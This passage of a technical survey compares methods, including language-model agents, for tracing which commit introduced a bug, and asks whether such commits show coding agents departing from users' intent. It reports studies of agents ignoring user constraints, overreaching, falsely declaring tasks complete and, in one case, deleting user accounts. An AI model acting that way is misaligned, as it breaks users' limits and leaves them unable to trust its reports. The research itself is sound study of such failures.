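Some of the commits that line tracing should find may be refactorings that went wrong. The missing `else` branch is an example, because the developer dropped it while simplifying a condition. Filtering out refactorings on the assumption that they never change behaviour will discard these commits.

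### What to expect in agent-written history

Most of these measurements come from code written before coding agents were common. Risse and Böhme also tested 100 Linux fixes from September 2025 to January 2026, and the original SZZ scored an F1 of 0.56, about the same as on the older sample. They did not measure agent-written code separately, so the rest of this section is inference from how the methods work.

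Tangled commits are probably more common when agents write the code. In the earlier example, a developer asked for a minimal database change and got a full migration workflow. If the extra work had stayed in, the commit would have been tangled. When an agent adds unrequested work like this to a bug fix, SZZ has more unrelated lines to trace. Users who make several requests and commit the whole session at once would also create tangled commits.

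Whether a fix only adds lines probably depends on what the agent did wrong. If the agent did too much, the user can delete the excess, and line tracing can follow the deleted lines back to the agent's commit. If the agent left something out, the fix may only add code, leaving no deleted lines to trace. For example, if a project's context file requires a test with every change and an agent omits one, line tracing will find nothing when a later commit adds the test. A collection of agent mistakes built with SZZ would therefore contain too few omissions relative to cases of overreach.

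It is less clear whether bugs that begin in other files should become more common or rarer. An agent can search a repository for every use of a function in seconds, so it should leave fewer outdated calls after renaming it. But an agent that edits many files for each request has more chances to miss a call.

Frequent rewriting would make the last edit to a line a worse guide to where a bug began. If an agent tidies existing code while making another change, tracing a later fix may lead to that commit instead of the one that introduced the bug. In a new project, if an agent wrote most of the program in one large first commit, most faulty lines will trace back to it. That result may be correct, but it would be as little help in understanding any particular mistake as the ActiveMQ import was.

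When an agent takes several attempts to fix a bug, the accuracy of line tracing depends on when the user commits. If the user commits every attempt, tracing back from the final fix will often stop at the last failed attempt instead of the commit that introduced the bug. Tracing is more likely to reach that commit if the user waits to commit until the fix works.

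## Finding the commit with a language model agent

A language model agent can read a fix, work out what went wrong and look for the cause in commits that line tracing doesn't reach. On a sample of Linux fixes, the best such agent had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the original SZZ. Some of the agents' answers that are still scored as wrong reflect errors in the reference labels, or bugs to which two commits contributed.

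### How the methods search

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4SZZ*, kept line tracing but used a model to choose which lines to trace and which result to accept. The model reads the fix and its message, summarises the cause of the bug and picks out the statements that seem faulty, which may include lines the fix did not change. To check whether the model can recognise the bug well enough to continue, LLM4SZZ gives it the code from just before and just after the fix, and the model must correctly identify whether each version contains the bug.

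If the model passes the check, LLM4SZZ traces the suspect statements and examines the resulting commits from newest to oldest. It returns the first commit where the model judges that the bug is present after the commit but not before it. If the model fails, or no commit fits, LLM4SZZ ranks the suspect statements, traces the top ones and returns the most recent commit.

In one Linux example, a loop read through a list without stopping other parts of the program from changing it. Tracing led to two commits. The newer one had only changed an argument in a logging call, and the bug was there before and after it, so the model moved on to the older commit, which had created the file.

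LLM4SZZ can choose only from commits that line tracing returns. AgenticSZZ, by Shi and colleagues, adds more candidates by building a graph of commits and the files and functions they changed. It starts from the traced commits and the fix, then searches back through the history of those files to collect up to 200 candidates. The agent is given the 20 highest-ranked ones, with traced commits at the top. It can look up a commit's details, follow links to related commits and read up to three diffs before it answers.

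The graph and the agent worked much better together than either did alone. On 2,102 fixes, the agent found 1,193 correct commits without the graph and 1,468 with it. Taking the graph's top-ranked candidate without an agent found 1,084. The agent followed the graph's links an average of 0.2 times per fix, so the graph seems to help mainly by supplying a longer list of candidates.

Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSZZ*, gave their agent five tools and up to 15 turns to use them. The tools can:

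- show a commit
- trace lines
- find commits that added or removed a piece of text
- follow the history of one function
- search all the code as it stood at a given commit

The instructions recommend starting with line tracing and looking past refactorings and merges. They also tell the agent to ask whether the bug would exist without the candidate commit.

One of the agent's successes involved a fix to a Linux storage driver. Line tracing led to a mechanical refactoring, so the agent searched the rest of the code for the function involved. It then followed the history of an older function to a shared-library commit that had rewritten the event handling four years before the fix.

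Risse and Böhme built SZZ-Agent, which works in two stages. The agent first examines the commits that line tracing returns and picks one or none. If it picks none, it searches the history of every file that the fix changed, repeatedly halving the range much as `git bisect` does. At each step, the agent reads the old version of the files to judge whether the bug is already there, instead of running a test. Once about 32 candidates remain, it reads their diffs and chooses one.

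Risse and Böhme then found that they could drop both stages. Their Simple-SZZ-Agent gets a folder with the diff of every commit that changed the same files as the fix, which can be thousands of commits. The agent searches the folder for short strings, typically about 21 characters long, taken from the fix and its message. In one case, according to the fix message, a function called `fsleep()` must not run in a certain context. A search for `fsleep` directly found the commit that had added the call.

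This kind of search can also find deleted lines that line tracing misses, such as the export line in the earlier example, because the folder includes the diff that removed it.

Kondo and colleagues removed the remaining guidance, giving Claude Code only a repository, the fix and a short prompt asking which commits had introduced the bug. In 79.7% of runs, it looked through the history first and then opened individual commits. More than half the runs began with a list of one-line commit messages. Only 1.3% of its Git commands were `git blame`.

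Researchers have also started to use language models to find the commits that introduced security vulnerabilities, as in *TraceVIC* (2026).

### Accuracy on Linux, GitHub and Apache projects

Risse and Böhme tested their agents on the same Linux, GitHub and Apache samples as the rule-based methods, with 75 to 243 fixes per sample. They removed the identifiers of the correct commits from the fix messages and blocked internet access. The table gives the F1 scores, along with those the AgenticSZZ and AgentSZZ papers report for their own methods.

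| Method | Model | Tested by | Linux | GitHub, C | GitHub, Java | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | None | Risse and Böhme | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| LLM4SZZ | GPT-4o-mini | Risse and Böhme | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SZZ-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | Risse and Böhme | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | Risse and Böhme | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
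| AgenticSZZ | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Shi and colleagues | 0.682 | 0.779 | 0.788 | 0.468 |
| AgentSZZ | GPT-5-mini | Lyu, Shi and colleagues | 0.748 | 0.815 | 0.735 | 0.556 |

On Linux, F1 rose from 0.64 for LLM4SZZ to 0.81 for Simple-SZZ-Agent, a bigger gain than the previous two decades of work had produced. The scores in the last two rows are pooled over larger samples, while Risse and Böhme averaged over fixes, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

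Every method does worst on the Apache projects, partly because many of those bugs have more than one cause. In the version that Tang, Liu and colleagues used, 241 fixes have 351 bug-introducing commits. A method that returns one commit per fix therefore cannot have a recall above 241/351, or about 0.69.

Memorised answers do not explain the agents' results. Most of the fixes predate August 2025, when the training data of Claude Opus 4.5 ends, and the original Linux messages name the commit at fault, so the model could have learned the answers in training. Risse and Böhme therefore tested the agents on their 100 Linux fixes from after that date, where SZZ-Agent scored 0.81 and Simple-SZZ-Agent 0.82. The training data may still have contained much of the older kernel code, including the commits that introduced the bugs, so the test doesn't show how well the agents would do on a private project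 absent from that data.

A better model alone does not explain the gains either, since it is of little use if the right commit isn't among its candidates. On Linux, LLM4SZZ scored 0.64 with its usual GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 with GPT-5.2 and 0.65 with Claude Opus 4.5, while SZZ-Agent scored 0.77 with the same Opus model. When Shi and colleagues switched to the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, AgenticSZZ's overall F1 rose from 0.669 to 0.751, but LLM4SZZ's barely moved, from 0.563 to 0.569.

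Weak models, however, do not always benefit from being free to search. Two of the smaller models that Shi and colleagues tried did worse on every dataset than a simple rule that returned the latest traced commit. Lyu, Shi and colleagues saw a similar problem when they ran mini-SWE-agent, a general-purpose agent, with GPT-5-mini. On the Java fixes, every answer it gave was right, but it found only 16% of the commits.

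Price predicts performance less reliably. Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.79 on the recent Linux fixes with MiniMax M2.5, at about $0.04 per fix. Its best score was 0.86, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, an open-source agent program, at $0.38 per fix.

Risse and Böhme also withheld parts of the fix from SZZ-Agent to see what it relied on:

| What the agent received | F1 on recent Linux fixes |
|---|---|
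| Neither message nor diff | 0.48 |
| Diff only | 0.73 |
| Message only | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.81 |

The original SZZ scored 0.56 on the same fixes. The commit message alone helped slightly more than the diff alone, though Linux developers write unusually thorough messages. A message that just says "fix export" would presumably help much less.

The halving search contributed little. When Risse and Böhme skipped it and let the agent choose directly from all the remaining candidates, F1 was 0.82 instead of 0.81, and the cost per fix fell from $0.67 to $0.33.

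### Clues in the fix message

Many fix messages name the commit that caused the bug, so tests normally remove its identifier to keep the agent from copying it. Kondo and colleagues found that this isn't enough, because 32 of the 79 Java fix messages they read, from 70 repositories, contained other clues to the answer. Seventeen described the change that had caused the bug, eleven linked to a related issue or pull request, six pointed to the change's author, and five gave a date or period.

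One fix repaired a chemistry program that kept writing the old name of a chemical species to a file. In the fix's commit message, the developer gave the identifier of the commit that introduced the bug, explained that the bug came from renaming species, and apologised for introducing it. Even without the identifier, an agent could search the history for renamings by that developer. Kondo and colleagues removed these clues but kept the description of the symptom and the repair.

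They then ran Claude Code three times on each fix, without internet access and in a copy of the repository that ended at the fix. They gave the same fixes and the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, to four other methods:

| Method | F1 | Seconds per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, unguided | 0.771 | 50 | $0.166 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.696 | 81 | $0.266 |
| AgentSZZ | 0.685 | 33 | $0.137 |
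| SZZ-Agent | 0.635 | 113 | $0.453 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.606 | 52 | $0.090 |

This is the fairest comparison so far, because all five methods used the same model and fixes. The lead over Simple-SZZ-Agent is statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.036 after correction for multiple comparisons).

LLM4SZZ's limited candidates explain part of Claude Code's lead. In 11 of the 15 cases that Claude Code solved and LLM4SZZ did not, the right commit was never among the candidates. AgentSZZ could search more widely, but it sometimes stopped at the first plausible commit that line tracing produced.

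It is hard to say how much the extra clues inflated earlier scores, because Kondo and colleagues did not run the same method with the clues left in. Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.75 on Java fixes in Risse and Böhme's study and 0.696 in Kondo and colleagues' study, but the model, sample and scoring also changed.

In a test without any commit messages, Claude Code's F1 fell only to 0.751, which was not a statistically significant drop, but it made 33% more tool calls and cost 20% more. The messages seem mainly to save Claude Code work. A history full of vague messages, whether people or agents wrote them, should therefore slow the search more than it reduces accuracy.

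Clues in commit messages can be useful in practice even if they spoil a test. If a user commits a fix with the message "remove the infinite scroll that the agent added on Tuesday", there is no reason to hide it from a method for finding the agent's mistake. Accuracy on messages without clues may understate how well a language model agent could find the mistake in such a history.

### Errors in the reference labels

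For 22 of the 79 fixes, Claude Code disagreed with the label in at least one of its three runs. Kondo and colleagues examined all 22 by hand and concluded that Claude Code was wrong in six, the label was wrong in seven, and the other nine were ambiguous or had incomplete labels.

In one error, the agent chose the commit that first added the code that was later repaired, and never properly examined a later commit that removed some timezone settings. In one wrong label, a developer fixed a bug in Android code but blamed a commit that changed only iOS code. The commit just before that one had caused the bug.

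Four of the nine unclear cases involved one commit that introduced a bug and another that triggered it. In two, it was unclear whether a slowdown or a warning from a code checker counts as a bug. In another two, the same change existed on two branches under different identifiers. In the last case, the fix repaired two bugs, but the label covered only one.

Kondo and colleagues then corrected four of the wrong labels in the dataset and dropped the other three, along with the nine unclear cases. On the remaining 67 fixes, Claude Code's F1 was 0.938, and Simple-SZZ-Agent's rose to 0.826.

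The 0.938 probably overstates Claude Code's performance. Claude Code had already matched the label in all three runs on 57 of the 67 fixes, and it had missed the label at least once on every fix that the researchers dropped. Its recall on the revised set was 63/67, or 0.94. With the twelve dropped fixes included, recall would fall between 63/79 (about 0.80) if all twelve counted as failures and 75/79 (about 0.95) if all counted as successes.

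The review was also uneven, because the researchers looked for other commits that might be responsible only where Claude Code disagreed with a label. Where it agreed, they just checked that the labelled commit fitted the fix. If Claude Code and the developer picked the same wrong commit, Claude Code's answer still counts as a success in the revised set, and a method that found the real cause still counts as having failed. This may be one reason why Claude Code's lead over Simple-SZZ-Agent grew from 0.075 to 0.112.

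The original 0.771 is probably too low, since at least seven of the 79 labels were wrong. For a better estimate, reviewers would need to check a random sample of fixes without seeing the agent's answer or the label.

Doubtful labels affect other tests too. Simple-SZZ-Agent failed on 13 of the 100 recent Linux fixes, and Risse and Böhme found the label questionable in three of those failures. They are not kernel experts and did not claim to know the right answer.

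### Planting a bug and triggering it

In the four cases with two responsible commits, an earlier commit had added code with a hidden flaw, and a later one changed how the program used that code. Kondo and colleagues confirmed this by running tests. With the same input, the code worked before the later commit, failed after it and worked again after the fix. The commit Claude Code chose tended to be the earlier one and the labelled commit the later one, but the reverse also happened.

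The earlier guest-order example works the same way, with one commit that assumed every order had a customer and a later one that allowed guest orders. Researchers have at least three rules for deciding which commit introduced such a bug:

- **The commit that planted it.** AgentSZZ's instructions say that a commit which merely exposes or triggers an existing bug does not count. That points to the commit with the assumption.
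- **The commit that triggered it.** A search by test, such as `git bisect`, leads to the commit that allowed guest orders.
- **Both.** Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *SZZBench*, built 279 small artificial histories with known answers. Their rule includes the commit where the failure first appears and any earlier commits that the failure depends on.

Under the strict scoring that SZZBench uses for most of its histories, an agent that named only one of the two commits would fail. The same answer could therefore be marked right in one study and wrong in another, even if everyone agreed about what had happened.

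If a person wrote the export and a coding agent added guest orders, the choice of rule also determines whether the person's commit or the agent's gets the blame. Researchers studying agents' mistakes need to choose a rule before they start counting.

### Remaining errors, and how to spot them

Bugs that begin in a file the fix doesn't change are still hard to trace. Simple-SZZ-Agent cannot find the commits that introduced them, because it searches only the history of the files that the fix changed. This rules out 5.5% of the Linux fixes and 13.2% of the Apache fixes in Risse and Böhme's samples. AgentSZZ can search other files, but it found only 37% of the responsible commits in such cases, compared with 14% for LLM4SZZ.

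It did better on fixes that only add lines, where it found 64% and LLM4SZZ found 41%. Higo and colleagues ran rule-based tools on SZZBench, and none of them solved any of its 17 histories about omissions and deletions. They have not yet reported results for language model agents.

When an agent picks the wrong commit, it usually picks one related to the right one. Lyu, Shi and colleagues examined 50 of AgentSZZ's errors. In 24, it chose a plausible related commit without tracing back to the original cause. In another 11, it stopped at a later related commit, such as a follow-up or a refactoring. AgentSZZ reported high confidence in 40 of the 50 wrong answers, so discarding its low-confidence answers would remove few of its mistakes.

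The amount of work an agent does may be a better warning sign. Claude Code made a median of five tool calls in the runs that matched the label and eight in those that did not. Risse and Böhme also found that failed searches usually took longer. Agreement between repeated runs is another clue. Claude Code gave the same answer in all three runs on 68 of the 79 fixes, and 57 of those answers matched the label. Three runs cost about $0.50 per fix, which is affordable for a few thousand fixes but expensive for millions.

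It may take less compute to search with SZZ and use language models only to check its answers. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tests this on pull requests whose cause is known from other evidence. SZZ gave 262 answers, of which 90 were wrong. A panel of language models rejected 77 of the wrong answers and 18 of the 172 right ones. Of the 167 answers left, 13 were wrong, so the error rate fell from 34% to about 8%. The panel can only reject answers, so a collection built this way would still miss the bugs that SZZ cannot trace.

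## Why a bug-introducing commit is not yet a departure from intent

Even if a tracing method identifies the right commit and an agent wrote it, the agent may have done exactly what the user wanted. A bug shows only that the code is wrong by somebody's standard, which may not be the user's.

### One commit, three requests

In the export example, an agent's commit C2 added two lines that skip archived orders. In June, somebody reported that old orders were missing, and the programmer deleted the two lines in C4. Assume that tracing works perfectly and leads from C4 to C2. The programmer could have made any of these requests before C2:

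| Request in May | Verdict on C2 |
|---|---|
| "Speed up the export, but keep the archived orders." | The agent broke an instruction. |
| "Speed up the export." | The agent misread the programmer's intention. |
| "Export active orders only." | The agent did as it was told, and the programmer regretted the request in June. |

The commits are identical in all three cases, so any method that uses only the commits must give the same answer each time. Labeling C2 a departure would be wrong for the third request, and not labeling it one would be wrong for the first two. A stronger language model would not help, because with the same input it could only estimate which kind of request users make most often.

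The second request is hard to judge even with the conversation available. Most people would expect a faster export to contain the same orders as before. But a programmer who thought nobody used the archived orders might have seen the two lines in May and accepted them. In that case, C2 matched what the programmer meant at the time, and the complaint in June came from someone with different needs.

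Commit messages can help somewhat. If the agent wrote the message for C2, it described the task as the agent understood it, and "Speed up export by skipping archived orders" would fit all three requests. The message for C4 is more useful if the programmer wrote something like "restore the archived orders I told the agent to keep", but "include archived orders in export" would again fit all three.

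### Code that was right when someone wrote it

The third request resembles what *How Bugs Are Born*, by Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues, calls an extrinsic bug. The paper defines a bug by comparing the software with its requirements "as defined at the moment being considered". A bug is intrinsic if a commit introduced code that was wrong by the requirements at the time. It is extrinsic if the code was right when written but became wrong because something else changed.

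One of their examples comes from ElasticSearch, a search engine that could download plugins from GitHub. About seven months after a developer wrote the download code, GitHub changed its interface and the downloads stopped working. The fix changed lines that had been correct until GitHub's change. The trigger was outside the repository, unlike the guest-order commit in the earlier example.

Another ElasticSearch bug involved an installation script that gave everything in a settings folder the permissions suited to ordinary files, which worked until the folder had subfolders. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues attribute the bug to changed requirements in one passage and to an omitted requirement in another. The difference matters for a study of intent, because an agent that ignored subfolders misread the request if the user had them in mind from the start, but not if the user thought of them later.

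Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues separate the two kinds of bug by imagining a "perfect test" that checks each version of a program against the requirements in force at the time. They work backwards from the fix to find the first version in the unbroken run of failures. If the commit that produced that version contains faulty code, it introduced the bug. If the requirements or the program's environment changed instead, no commit introduced the bug, and the first failing version is only the first one committed after the change.

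Under the request "Export active orders only", C2 would pass this test, because it was required to leave out archived orders. The test would start to fail when the programmer changed their mind. If that happened before the automatic formatter ran, the first commit to fail would be C3, even though it changed only the indentation.

Nobody can actually run such a test. The researchers read bug reports, code reviews and old versions of the code, and worked out the results in their heads for 116 bugs in ElasticSearch and Nova, a part of the OpenStack cloud software:

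| Origin of the bug | Nova | ElasticSearch |
|---|---|---|
| A commit that the researchers found | 34 | 38 |
| A commit that they could not find | 4 | 7 |
| No commit (extrinsic) | 12 | 5 |
| Unsure | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 57 | 59 |

Across both projects, 15% of the bugs had no introducing commit, and the researchers could not classify another 14%. They suspect that Nova has more extrinsic bugs because it runs close to the operating system on many platforms. Some of the classifications are disputable. One Nova bug appeared when developers added a condition that needed disk information that many existing function calls did not supply. The researchers call this a changed requirement, but someone else might blame the commit that added the condition.

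They were not developers on either project. They considered asking the people who were, but pointed out that developers may have forgotten old requirements or may misinterpret them in hindsight. People who use coding agents may do the same. A programmer asked in June what they wanted in May may misremember, especially after a month of complaints about missing orders, so the message they typed in May is better evidence.

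Even people who know a project well can disagree about what it is supposed to do. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues dropped one Nova report because the developers could not agree whether it described a bug. A command let administrators name a customer account, but ignored the name unless they also asked to search all accounts. One developer thought this was correct, while another thought naming an account should imply the wider search. If an agent had written the command, they would presumably have disagreed about whether the agent had misread the request.

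The perfect test also relies on the old requirements being right. If a user gives an agent the wrong tax rate and the agent puts it into an invoice program, the test passes at that commit because the program meets the requirement. Tracing a later fix back will lead to the agent's commit, even though the user made the mistake.

### Bug reports that do not describe bugs

Tracing starts from a bug fix, so its results also depend on what people call a bug. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, spent about 725 hours classifying 7,401 reports of resolved issues from five Java projects. One researcher classified every report by the work it had led to. A second checked the 3,093 that seemed misclassified, without seeing the first researcher's answers, and the two settled 340 disagreements together.

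They found that 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs did not describe bugs. These were improvements to existing functions (9.0% of all reports filed as bugs), documentation problems (5.1%), requests for new features (3.9%), refactoring (2.8%) and other tasks (13.0%). One such report in Lucene, a search library, led to a new versioning mechanism.

Misclassification remains common even among reports that led to code changes. Herzig and colleagues found that, on average, 29% of the bug reports they could link to a source code change were misclassified. *Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019) later found a higher rate in 38 Apache projects, with 0.74 misclassified bug reports for every correct one, or about 43% of the total. Combined with wrong links between reports and commits, these errors led to the paper's figure, given earlier, that only about half of the commits SZZ identifies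 as bug fixes really are.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports a similar gap for agents. In that study, 22.9% of merged agent pull requests had a possible follow-up fix within 30 days, but only 4.5% had a verified one.

Herzig and colleagues suspect that most of the misclassification happens because the person who reports a problem chooses its category. Users tend to call anything that fails to meet their expectations a bug, many bug trackers default to "bug", and developers have little reason to correct the category after solving the problem.

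A bug report records an unmet expectation, but the person who files it is often not the person who asked for the code, so it may not show what the user intended. In the export example, the "somebody" who reported the missing orders could have been an accountant who had never heard of the request in May, and whose expectations the agent had no way of knowing.

Removing everything that is not a real bug could also remove evidence of departures from intent. Herzig and colleagues counted a change that brings an existing feature into line with its specification as an improvement rather than a bug fix. If an agent built a feature that didn't match its specification, the later correction would be unusually good evidence of a departure, but it could be excluded from a collection of bug fixes.

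A study of only bug fixes would probably miss the pagination case in the same way. The infinite scroll worked, so a developer who later wanted page buttons might well have filed a feature request. Including feature requests would recover cases like this, but it would also bring in every new idea that users have had since the agent finished.

### Misunderstanding the code

In other cases, the agent did introduce a real bug, but it had understood the request correctly. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 400 attempts by four language models at tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems from real repositories. A language model extracted 76,537 checkable claims from the models' written reasoning, and an agent then checked each claim against the task description, the original code and the documentation of the libraries that code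 used.

The models were wrong in 5.5% of their claims about what the task required. They were wrong more than twice as often about how the existing code worked (13.5%) and about whether a proposed change would have the intended effect (14.7%). Claims about requirements made up just under a third of the total, so errors about requirements were about 16% of all wrong claims. Human reviewers checked a sample of the claims marked as wrong and confirmed 86.3% of them.

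In one task, a model had to make a program reject invalid settings for Redis, a data store. It wrote a function to check the settings, believing the program would call it automatically. But the program only checked its top-level settings, so the function never ran. If someone had merged this code and repaired it later, tracing could have led to the right commit. A reader who concluded from that commit that the model had misread the request would have been wrong, because the model knew what it was supposed to build.

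It makes more sense to distinguish bugs from departures from intent, because they call for different remedies. In the Redis case, the model needed to read more of the code, and a clearer request would not have helped. Every bug departs from what the user wanted in a loose sense, but if that were enough, the two terms would mean the same thing, and finding the commit that introduced the bug would complete the trace.

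The 5.5% figure is probably an underestimate for everyday use, because task descriptions in SWE-bench Pro spell out the required behaviour in detail, whereas real users write things like "could we paginate?" The figures also count claims, and many wrong claims do no harm. At least one wrong claim appeared in 96.7% of the attempts that solved their tasks.

In about two-thirds of the confirmed cases where the models did get a requirement wrong, they got its scope wrong, applying it to too many situations or too few. One model decided that a task only required part of the program to accept a new option, and left the related command suggestions switched off. The researchers' tests did not cover the suggestions, so the attempt counted as a success. A user who didn't notice the missing suggestions would never commit a fix, so the version history would contain nothing to trace.

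### Seven ways that agents fail their users

The best evidence on how often agents depart from intent comes from conversations. Tang and colleagues combined two collections of sessions, together covering 1,639 repositories from September 2024 to April 2026. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, to analyze each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may concern an instruction in the third. For each episode of misalignment, the model's output had to include what the user wanted, what the agent did instead and how the user reacted, with quotations from the conversation.

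This produced 29,896 records. In a second pass, the same model checked only whether the quotations supported the description, and it kept 16,118 records. Around 42% of the rejected records mainly reflected the model's own expectations, for example where it labelled unrequested work as a fault although the user had not complained. The other 58% relied on things the log did not show, such as whether the agent had edited a file outside the visible chat.

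Without the second pass, almost half the data would have been unsupported accusations. Tang and colleagues also tried a shorter set of instructions for the second pass, which let more records through. They read 30 of the additional records and judged 27 to be wrong. The precision of 0.93 given earlier applies to the full instructions. A language model that judged commits without any conversation would have even less evidence to check its own expectations against.

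The researchers sorted the episodes into seven kinds. The labels are reasonably reliable, since the model matched an expert standard on 84% of a sample of 100, and the two experts had agreed with each other on 79%. About 30% of the episodes belong to more than one kind, so the shares add up to about 130%.

| Kind | Share of episodes | Example | What a later fix could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | 38.33% | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration workflow | Unwanted code, but not broken rules about how to work |
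| Misread intent | 26.95% | Building infinite scroll when asked to paginate | The replaced feature, though the fix may look like a redesign |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.58% | Declaring ten out of ten tasks complete when a database column was missing | The missing column, but not the false claim |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | Adding a test that expected the year 1961 where the program gives 1936 | The faulty code |
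| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | Blaming old build settings for errors in the project's own files | Usually the original fault |
| Overreach | 10.20% | Changing the shape of the slides when asked why one was landscape | The unrequested change |
| Faulty command | 2.87% | Joining commands with `&&` in a shell that doesn't accept it | Usually nothing |

Whether a broken constraint leaves a trace depends on what it was about. Line tracing can follow excess code once somebody deletes it, but many of the constraints concerned the agent's behavior. Users told agents to stop asking for confirmation, to reuse an existing to-do list, or to mark a task as done only after approval. An agent can ignore all of these and still produce the same code. Tang and colleagues do not report how many constraints were of each type.

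In one of the worst cases, a developer wanted help setting up passwordless login. The agent changed the configuration in a way that deleted the existing user accounts, then proposed changes that would have deleted them again. The developer reverted the code. If both versions had been committed, the history would show a configuration change and its reversal, but not the data loss.

Misread intent would be the most important kind of departure for tracing to find, and the three requests show why it is hard to find. In 44.1% of these episodes, the user had left something important unsaid, and the agent filled the gap with a plausible choice. Such choices tend to produce working code, so a later commit that replaces the code will often look like ordinary development.

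An agent gives an inaccurate self-report in the conversation, so a fix can show only the defect that the report left out. In the table's example, the user asked the agent to confirm that a task was complete. The agent said that everything was in place, and the program then failed because a database column didn't exist. A fix would add the column, and would look the same if the agent had said the task was unfinished. The version history contains the false claim only if the agent repeats it in a commit message or a pull request description.

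Tracing can lead to the wrong commit when an agent misdiagnoses a problem. If the agent commits a change that does nothing, a later fix will usually repair the original fault. Tracing back from that fix leads to whoever introduced the fault, possibly years before the agent arrived. The agent's useless change may stay in the code indefinitely because it does no harm.

Overreach also leaves excess code to trace. But users can often see at once that an agent has changed too much, and undoing the extra work themselves may be easier than explaining what to undo. Among episodes with a visible resolution, users took over the work more often after overreach (13.33%) than after any other kind. Much of the unrequested code probably never reaches a commit.

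Tracing works best on faulty implementations, because the agent attempted the right task and got the code wrong. These cases are also the least informative about intent.

### How many episodes could leave a trace

Tang and colleagues also recorded whether each episode had damaged anything. In 90.5% of episodes, the user lost only time or trust. In 1,372 episodes (8.5%), the agent damaged the code, the project or something outside it, and in all but 11 of these the damage was easy to reverse.

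About 1,040 of the 1,372 episodes (75.8%) affected the code or the task at hand, which is 6.5% of the total. The rest involved other parts of the project (18.5%, such as work committed to the wrong branch), external systems (3.6%), or the user's own computer and its settings (2.1%).

The 6.5% is a rough guide to how many episodes could lead to a later fix. It may be too high because it measures damage during the session, and many users would have repaired the code before committing it. It could also be an underestimate, since unwanted code that works does not necessarily count as damage. The pagination episode, for example, is in the "time or trust" group, even though the agent had built the wrong feature and the developer could have committed it. Severity was also the least reliable label, with the model matching the expert standard only 64% of the time.

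Just over half of the 1,372 damaging episodes, about 720, were also ordinary coding errors. These were the quarter of faulty implementations that caused damage. A collection of agent mistakes built from later fixes would therefore probably contain far more coding errors than the conversations do, and fewer broken constraints and misread requests.

The rates also differ by type of tool. Users of agents inside a code editor reported faulty implementations in 22.9% of episodes, compared with 8.5% for users of command-line agents, who tend to delegate larger tasks. Broken constraints were more common on the command line, at 49.5% compared with 32.3% in editors. Calculated separately for each type of tool, damage to code or the current task accounts for about 7.5% of editor episodes and 4.5% of command-line episodes.

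Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of those episodes, while faulty implementations and overreach made up a shrinking one. If that continues, a smaller share of what users object to will be visible in the code. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than obeying constraints and reporting honestly, because correct code is easier to measure.

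### What conversations and commits leave out

Conversations show what users noticed and complained about during a session. In the export example, the programmer noticed nothing in May, so a search of that session for pushback would find none. In June, the programmer might have asked for the archived orders back in a new session, which would look like a new task to anyone reading only that session. The version history connects the two dates, because the lines deleted in June are the ones the agent added in May.

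Tang and colleagues expect users' unreported manual fixes to hide small coding errors more than broken constraints or overreach. A small error can be quicker to fix than to describe to the agent. If the user had already committed the error, the fix appears in the version history as a separate commit that SZZ can trace. Otherwise, neither the conversation nor the version history records the fix.

The history leaves out changes that somebody stopped before they were merged. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 3,225 bug fixes that four agents had proposed on GitHub. Developers merged some of them, but 1,497 (46.4%) were closed without being merged. No later commit will repair these changes, because they never became part of the main version.

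Few of the rejections were clearly about intent. In a sample of 306, the researchers attributed two to a misunderstanding of the requirements and eight to an approach that the developers did not want. Another 53 proposals had been inactive for too long, and the researchers found no clear reason for 151. Misunderstandings may be more common when agents build new features, since a bug report usually makes fairly clear what the software should do.

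Departures that nobody notices are missing from both records. If the shop in the example never needed its old orders, the export would go on leaving them out, and the programmer would have no reason to complain or to commit a fix.

We would need a study that combines the two records to say what share of the departures in a history also appear as pushback in a log. But a log can be useful even without pushback. The repair in June shows that C2 is the commit to look at, and the programmer's request from May is all someone needs to judge it. The request would usually show whether the agent had broken an instruction, even though the programmer said nothing at the time.

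## Connecting a commit to the agent and the request behind it

To judge C2 by the programmer's request, someone has to start from the two lines that C4 deleted and identify the commit, the agent, the session, the request and finally the turn where the agent went wrong. Each link needs different data:

| Link | Data it needs | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Line to commit | The version history | Tracing stops at the wrong commit |
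| Commit to agent | The agent's own account, a mention in the commit message or an attribution record | The agent commits under the user's name |
| Commit to session | An identifier stored with the commit | A merge drops the identifier, or nobody recorded the session |
| Session to request | A log that ties each edit to a message | One session contains many requests |
| Request to faulty turn | Someone's judgement of the log | The agent went wrong long before it wrote the line |

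The version history covers the first link and sometimes the second. The others depend on somebody having kept a record while the agent worked.

### Recognising an agent's commits

Many agents commit under the user's name. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked for four kinds of trace in an archive of more than 180 million repositories. They checked 495 of the matches by hand to estimate precision:

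| Trace | Example | Precision, October 2025 data | Precision, April 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | OpenHands commits under its own name | 100% | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | A line naming Claude as co-author | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| A tag on the author's name | "(aider)" after the developer's name | 78.9% | 86.8% |
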